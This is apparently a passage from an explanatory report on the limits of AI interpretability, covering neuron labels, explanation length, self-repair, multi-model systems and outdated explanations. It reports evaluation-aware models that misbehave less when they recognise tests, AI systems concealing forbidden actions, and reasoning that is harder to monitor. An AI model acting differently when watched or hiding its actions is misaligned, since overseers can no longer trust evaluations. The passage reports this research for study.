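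Their descriptions of individual neurons were also fairly informative. A language model that saw only the description could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo at best. A brief description therefore lost about a quarter of the neuron's measurable effect, even under favourable conditions.

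Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The main historical case is InceptionV1, an older relative of the network that classifies faces in ASAM. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems instead, and reports that in a version with the same size and training data but later design improvements, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

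If this holds for language models, it would make the work of researchers and auditors much easier. It would help less for someone reading a 100-word explanation, because even if every neuron had a clear label, an answer could depend on ten thousand of them, and someone would still have to choose which few to mention. Cammarata also worked on the Qwen study, so the two sources are not independent.

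### The trade-off between length and faithfulness

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, state this choice formally. Let *M* be what the model computes, *E* an explanation of it, and *L* the length of a description in bits. Then

*L*(*M*) = *L*(*E*) + *L*(*M* | *E*)

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second measures how unfaithful it is, as the length of the corrections that would turn the explanation back into the model. Since researchers have the model and can measure the error, Gauderis and colleagues propose to set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it:

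minimise *L*(*E*) subject to *d*(*M*, *M*ᴇ) ≤ ε

*M*ᴇ is the model someone would rebuild from the explanation, *d* measures how far *M*ᴇ is from the real model, and ε is the largest error the reader will tolerate. The loan model is small enough to try this on by hand. Its four scores are 50, 60, 70 and 95, and the pass mark is 65.

| Explanation | Numbers in it | Largest error in a score | Decisions it gets right |
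|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores about 72.5 | 1 | 22.5 | 2 of 4 |
| About 82.5 with a steady job, about 55 without | 2 | 12.5 | 4 of 4 |
| 95 with a steady job and low debt, about 60 otherwise | 2 | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| 46.25, plus 27.5 for a steady job and 17.5 for low debt | 3 | 3.75 | 4 of 4 |
| 50, plus 20 for a steady job, 10 for low debt and 15 for both | 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

A reader who can tolerate an error of 5 points needs an explanation with three numbers, while one who can tolerate 10 points needs only two. There are two explanations of that shorter length, and which is better depends on *d*. The one with more accurate scores wrongly implies that someone with a steady job and high debt would be refused a loan. The other makes larger errors, but it is better for an applicant who only wants to know who gets a loan.

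Nobody can draw up such a table for a large language model. The explanation's length is fixed in advance at 100 words, so the error is whatever remains at that length, and the reader has no way to see it.

Gauderis and colleagues add a stricter requirement, that an explanation be detailed enough to rebuild each part it covers, within the tolerance. This would rule out Claude's story about carrying the 1, which matches the model's answers but not its method. However, a small tolerance for each part does not guarantee a small error overall. If each of 32 layers kept 99% of what mattered and the losses compounded, only about 72% would remain.

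Complexity also has a part that no formula can determine, because unfamiliar components take longer to explain than familiar ones. If a new way of dividing the model shortens its description by 1,000 bits, but the reader needs 1,500 more bits to understand the new parts, the explanation is worse. The paper's proof that compression improves explanations rests on a strong assumption, that the measure of length already favours structures people find easy. The paper also leaves open how to measure faithfulness and complexity efficiently in large models, so for now the framework is better at making the trade-off between them explicit than at showing how far to simplify.

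### Components that can replace one another

To find out whether a component matters, researchers often disable it and see whether the answer changes. This fails when another component can take over. Suppose A and B can each contribute 10 points to the score for "Austin", and the model uses whichever contribution is larger:

- With both, the contribution is 10.
- Without A, it is 10, because B supplies it.
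- Without B, it is 10, because A supplies it.
- Without either, it is 0.

Testing the two components one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows that the answer depends on having at least one. Each would get a Shapley value of 5 points, but calculating these values exactly requires testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A model with 32 attention units in each of its 32 layers has 1,024 units, which form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million groups of three.

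In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention units that normally supplied "Mary", other units took over and the model could still do the task.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by its interpretability team, lists self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is disabled, among the obstacles to a full account of a model. The team objects that interventions no longer give clean information. This is a serious problem for the field because interventions are also the best available check on read-outs. If intervening on a component changes the answer, that is still good evidence that the component can affect it, but a lack of change is much weaker evidence that the component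 was irrelevant.

Brief explanations tend to name one cause, which can mislead readers when another cause would have produced the same result. "Component A produced the answer" may be correct, yet a reader will probably take it to mean that the answer would have been different without A. Similarly, if a lender's refusal letter mentions only one of two problems that would each be enough for a refusal, the applicant can correct that problem and still be refused.

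### Concepts without a ready word

Even when a method finds the right component, there may be no good name for it. Suppose a loan model trained on bank transactions computes a quantity that rises with late-night purchases, frequent small transfers and bills paid a day early, and that predicts missed repayments. A lender might call it "financial stress". The label is short and plausible, but the model never measured stress, so an applicant who replied with proof of a comfortable income would be disputing the label rather than what the model computed.

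In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues argued that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and proposed inventing new words for concepts that people and models do not yet share. This could work for researchers, who can learn a new word from many examples. It is much less practical in a letter that the applicant will read once. The lender would do better to list the transactions that raised the quantity, even if the list is longer and less satisfying than a name.

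In the terms of Gauderis and colleagues, a missing word makes an explanation longer, not impossible. How often the problem arises is uncertain. Short descriptions in ordinary English predicted much of what Qwen's neurons did, which is encouraging. But 73% is also what one would expect if a description captured the familiar part of a concept and missed the rest. A natural language autoencoder could hide the problem, because its training pushes it to write readable English even when English lacks the right word.

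Williams and colleagues point out a related confusion in how researchers use the word "feature". It can mean something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, or the thing in the world that this represents, such as Texas. Experiments can show that a direction exists and affects the answer without establishing whether it represents Texas, places near Dallas or just texts that mention Texas. A one-word label gives readers one interpretation without the evidence for it.

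### Systems made of several models and tools

Many commercial systems combine several models with search tools, databases and fixed rules, unlike the single models discussed so far. A lender could have one language model summarise an applicant's documents, a search tool look up their employment, a second model calculate the score and ordinary software compare it with the pass mark.

Suppose the search tool returns the register entry from March and misses the payslips from April. A perfect read-out of the second model would correctly show that it registered "no steady job" and lowered the score as a result, but the mistake happened before that model received anything. To find it, someone would have to replace the search result with the payslips, rerun the rest of the system and see whether the refusal disappears.

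Such tests become harder as a system grows. If each of four parts might be at fault, there are 16 combinations of original and corrected parts. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may go differently even when nobody has changed anything. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of going the same way again, the whole run repeats only 59% of the time. Google DeepMind cites random sampling, long exchanges and the use of tools as reasons why the computation has become much more complicated to explain.

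Length also adds to the work. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may process 100,000 tokens. The model at the start of this section would compute about 13 billion activation values for that many tokens. The lender may not be able to inspect any of these values if the models belong to different suppliers.

In one way, though, a system of several models can be easier to explain than a single large one, because its parts exchange messages and documents that people can read and store. In the loan example, an auditor with those records could find the old register entry without looking inside either model. The messages can be incomplete in the same ways as a chain of thought, but what the search tool returned is a matter of fact. A lender that builds such a system should therefore log what passes between the parts before it spends money on reading any model's activations.

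### Explanations that go out of date

The refused applicant's letter says that less debt alone would not have been enough. Suppose the lender replaces version 3.2 of its model with a version that gives 15 points for low debt instead of 10. Someone with low debt and no steady job now scores 65 and gets the loan. The letter still correctly explains the refusal in June, so it remains valid as grounds for an appeal, but it is now wrong as advice on what to do next. It also doesn't warn the applicant that this could happen. A date and a sentence saying that the rules may change would help.

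Updates also affect the tools for reading language models. Researchers train each probe, sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder on one model's activations, so a new model needs new tools. Small changes may be less of a problem. Blasi Núñez and colleagues got useful text about altered models from an autoencoder built for the original, though they were looking for the alteration itself.

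A method can also become less informative from one model to the next. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who had tested the older models' written reasoning and found it informative would have to test the newer models' reasoning too. Cammarata's comparison of image networks suggests that the change does not always go in this direction, so a developer cannot assume that newer models are harder to read.

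### How the research teams judge these limits

Two of the leading teams have reduced their ambitions. One of them, at Google DeepMind, wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering of models "still feel[s] far out of reach" and that it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations. When it tried them on practical tasks, the results were mostly poor. For instance, it expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

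It now recommends choosing a specific problem, trying the simplest methods first and testing whether they solve it. Its main example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests of the model's conduct, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers understood the model only partially, but well enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

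A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" or what in its surroundings influenced it.

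These reasons concern urgency more than failure, so the announcement is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that full understanding is unattainable. DeepMind doesn't rule out full understanding either. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that ordinary testing misses. Cammarata is the most optimistic, and the disagreement may narrow if other groups repeat the neuron experiments on more models. Meanwhile, both large teams are working on limited questions that they can test by experiment, an approach the selection argument also supports.

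Regulated firms have begun to try these methods. In September 2026, two analysts at Barclays published *Beyond the black box: interpretability of LLMs in finance* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a technical paper on using a model's internals to identify and locate changes in how it computes. This could help when a model is updated, because a bank needs to know what the new version does differently. The following month, the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presented the work as a method for monitoring AI.

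Shater heads the Risk AI/ML group at Barclays, according to Risk.net's author page, so the natural users are the bank's own risk specialists. They would need access to the model's activations. A bank has that access when it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but usually not when it uses a commercial model.
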